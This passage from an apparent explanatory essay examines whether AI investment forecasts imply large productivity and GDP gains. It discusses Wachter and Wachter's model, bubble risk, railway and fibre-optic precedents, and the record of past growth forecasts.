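They infer from these figures that the firms expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so if the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced old equipment, the firms owned about $620 billion worth of equipment. In their model, a 2.7-fold rise in productivity makes it profitable to own 2.7 times as much equipment, or about $1,670 billion. The firms would have to spend $1,050 billion on the increase, $155 billion on replacements in the first year and $1,250 billion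 on replacements over the next three years. The total is about $2,450 billion, which matches the firms' spending for 2024 to 2027.

Three-quarters of that money is forecast spending for 2026 and 2027. If spending in 2027 only equalled the forecast for 2026, the same calculation would give a factor of 2.4. If spending stayed at its 2025 level in both years, the factor would be 1.7.

The effect on the whole economy is much smaller because the AI sector starts at about 3% of output. A 2.7-fold gain adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or roughly 0.75 percentage points a year. IT contributed about as much between 1974 and 1995. Wachter and Wachter also consider further gains of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years. One more gain would raise the total addition to GDP to 20%, and two would raise it to 58%. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the investment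 figures support the 5% estimate but not the 58% one.

The model also adds AI output to the rest of GDP without letting the price of that output fall as it becomes abundant. In the past, the price of computing fell almost as fast as the quantity people bought rose. If the same happens with AI, or if bottlenecks elsewhere in production limit its value, even 5% could be too high.

The most important assumption is that the firms are not wasting their money. The calculation gives the productivity gain that would justify the investment, but Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong about that gain. In a bubble, customers would not pay enough for AI services, so the firms would cut their spending and might default on their debts. The actual productivity gain would then be smaller than 2.7-fold and might be close to zero.

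Firms can also overinvest when the technology works. If five companies each build enough data centres to win most of the same market, some of the capacity will go unused. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, said "there will be overbuild" in an interview quoted in *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*. But cautious managers may invest too little, in which case the calculation would understate the gain.

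In Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of repeated booms raises expected long-term growth to about 7% a year, but the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Investors expect to be richer on average but are also much less certain of it, so they save more as a precaution. Investment and interest rates can therefore seem to support opposite forecasts even if both reflect the same beliefs.

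### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, a level that AI investment was on course to pass in 2026. Telecoms firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. IT still raised productivity growth in those years, so a useful technology can produce a bubble. A crash in AI investment would therefore be poor evidence that the technology had failed.

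Wachter and Wachter consider American railways the closest precedent. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916. Railways abandoned about 63% of the peak mileage, but mostly decades after the peak, when cars and motorways took their traffic. Income per head rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, which Wachter and Wachter treat as a sign that the productivity gains were large and real.

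A 2.8-fold rise over sixty years, however, is only 1.7% a year. The railway boom was one of the largest investment booms in American history, and the technology clearly worked, yet the boom coincided with growth slightly below the later trend. Growth might have been slower without railways, but the precedent doesn't support a forecast of double-digit growth.

AI equipment also loses its value much faster than railway track. Firms that lay too much track or cable can wait decades for demand to catch up, but servers have a useful life of about four years, so surplus ones will be nearly worthless by the time they are needed.

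### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters often misjudge GDP growth even for the current quarter. Economist Writing Every Day's *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?* (2026) compares predictions for the last quarter of 2025 from statistical models, betting markets and expert surveys. All were well above 2%, and some were above 3%. The first official estimate was 1.4%, which statisticians later cut to 0.5%. The quarter included a long federal government shutdown, and such shocks matter much less to a twenty-year average. The miss is therefore weak evidence about long-run forecasts, whose errors come mostly from changes in the trend.

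Predictions about AI have been both too early and too late. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of what computers would soon do was far too early. In surveys published in 2018 and 2022, the median machine-learning researcher expected AI to outperform people at every task by about 2060. In the next survey, of 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047. Nobody knows yet which date is more accurate, but an estimate that moves thirteen years between two surveys should not carry much weight.

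The record is too short to judge how well bond markets forecast growth. Chow and colleagues find that growth has tended to be faster after periods of high real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But their American data for ten-year bonds begin in 1999 and their growth data end in 2022, which leaves only about two separate decades to compare. The highest ten-year real yield on record, 4.41%, was in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. By the simple formula, that yield implied that investors expected consumption per head to grow by 3.4% a year. The productivity boom ended about four years later. But the market for these bonds was small at the time. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) notes that the limited supply of thirty-year TIPS exaggerated the swings in their yields.

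Musk's prediction will be much easier to check than the survey forecasts for 2030 to 2050, which will take decades. For the economy to double by 2032, growth has to average at least 12% a year from 2026, and every year of ordinary growth raises the rate needed in the remaining years.
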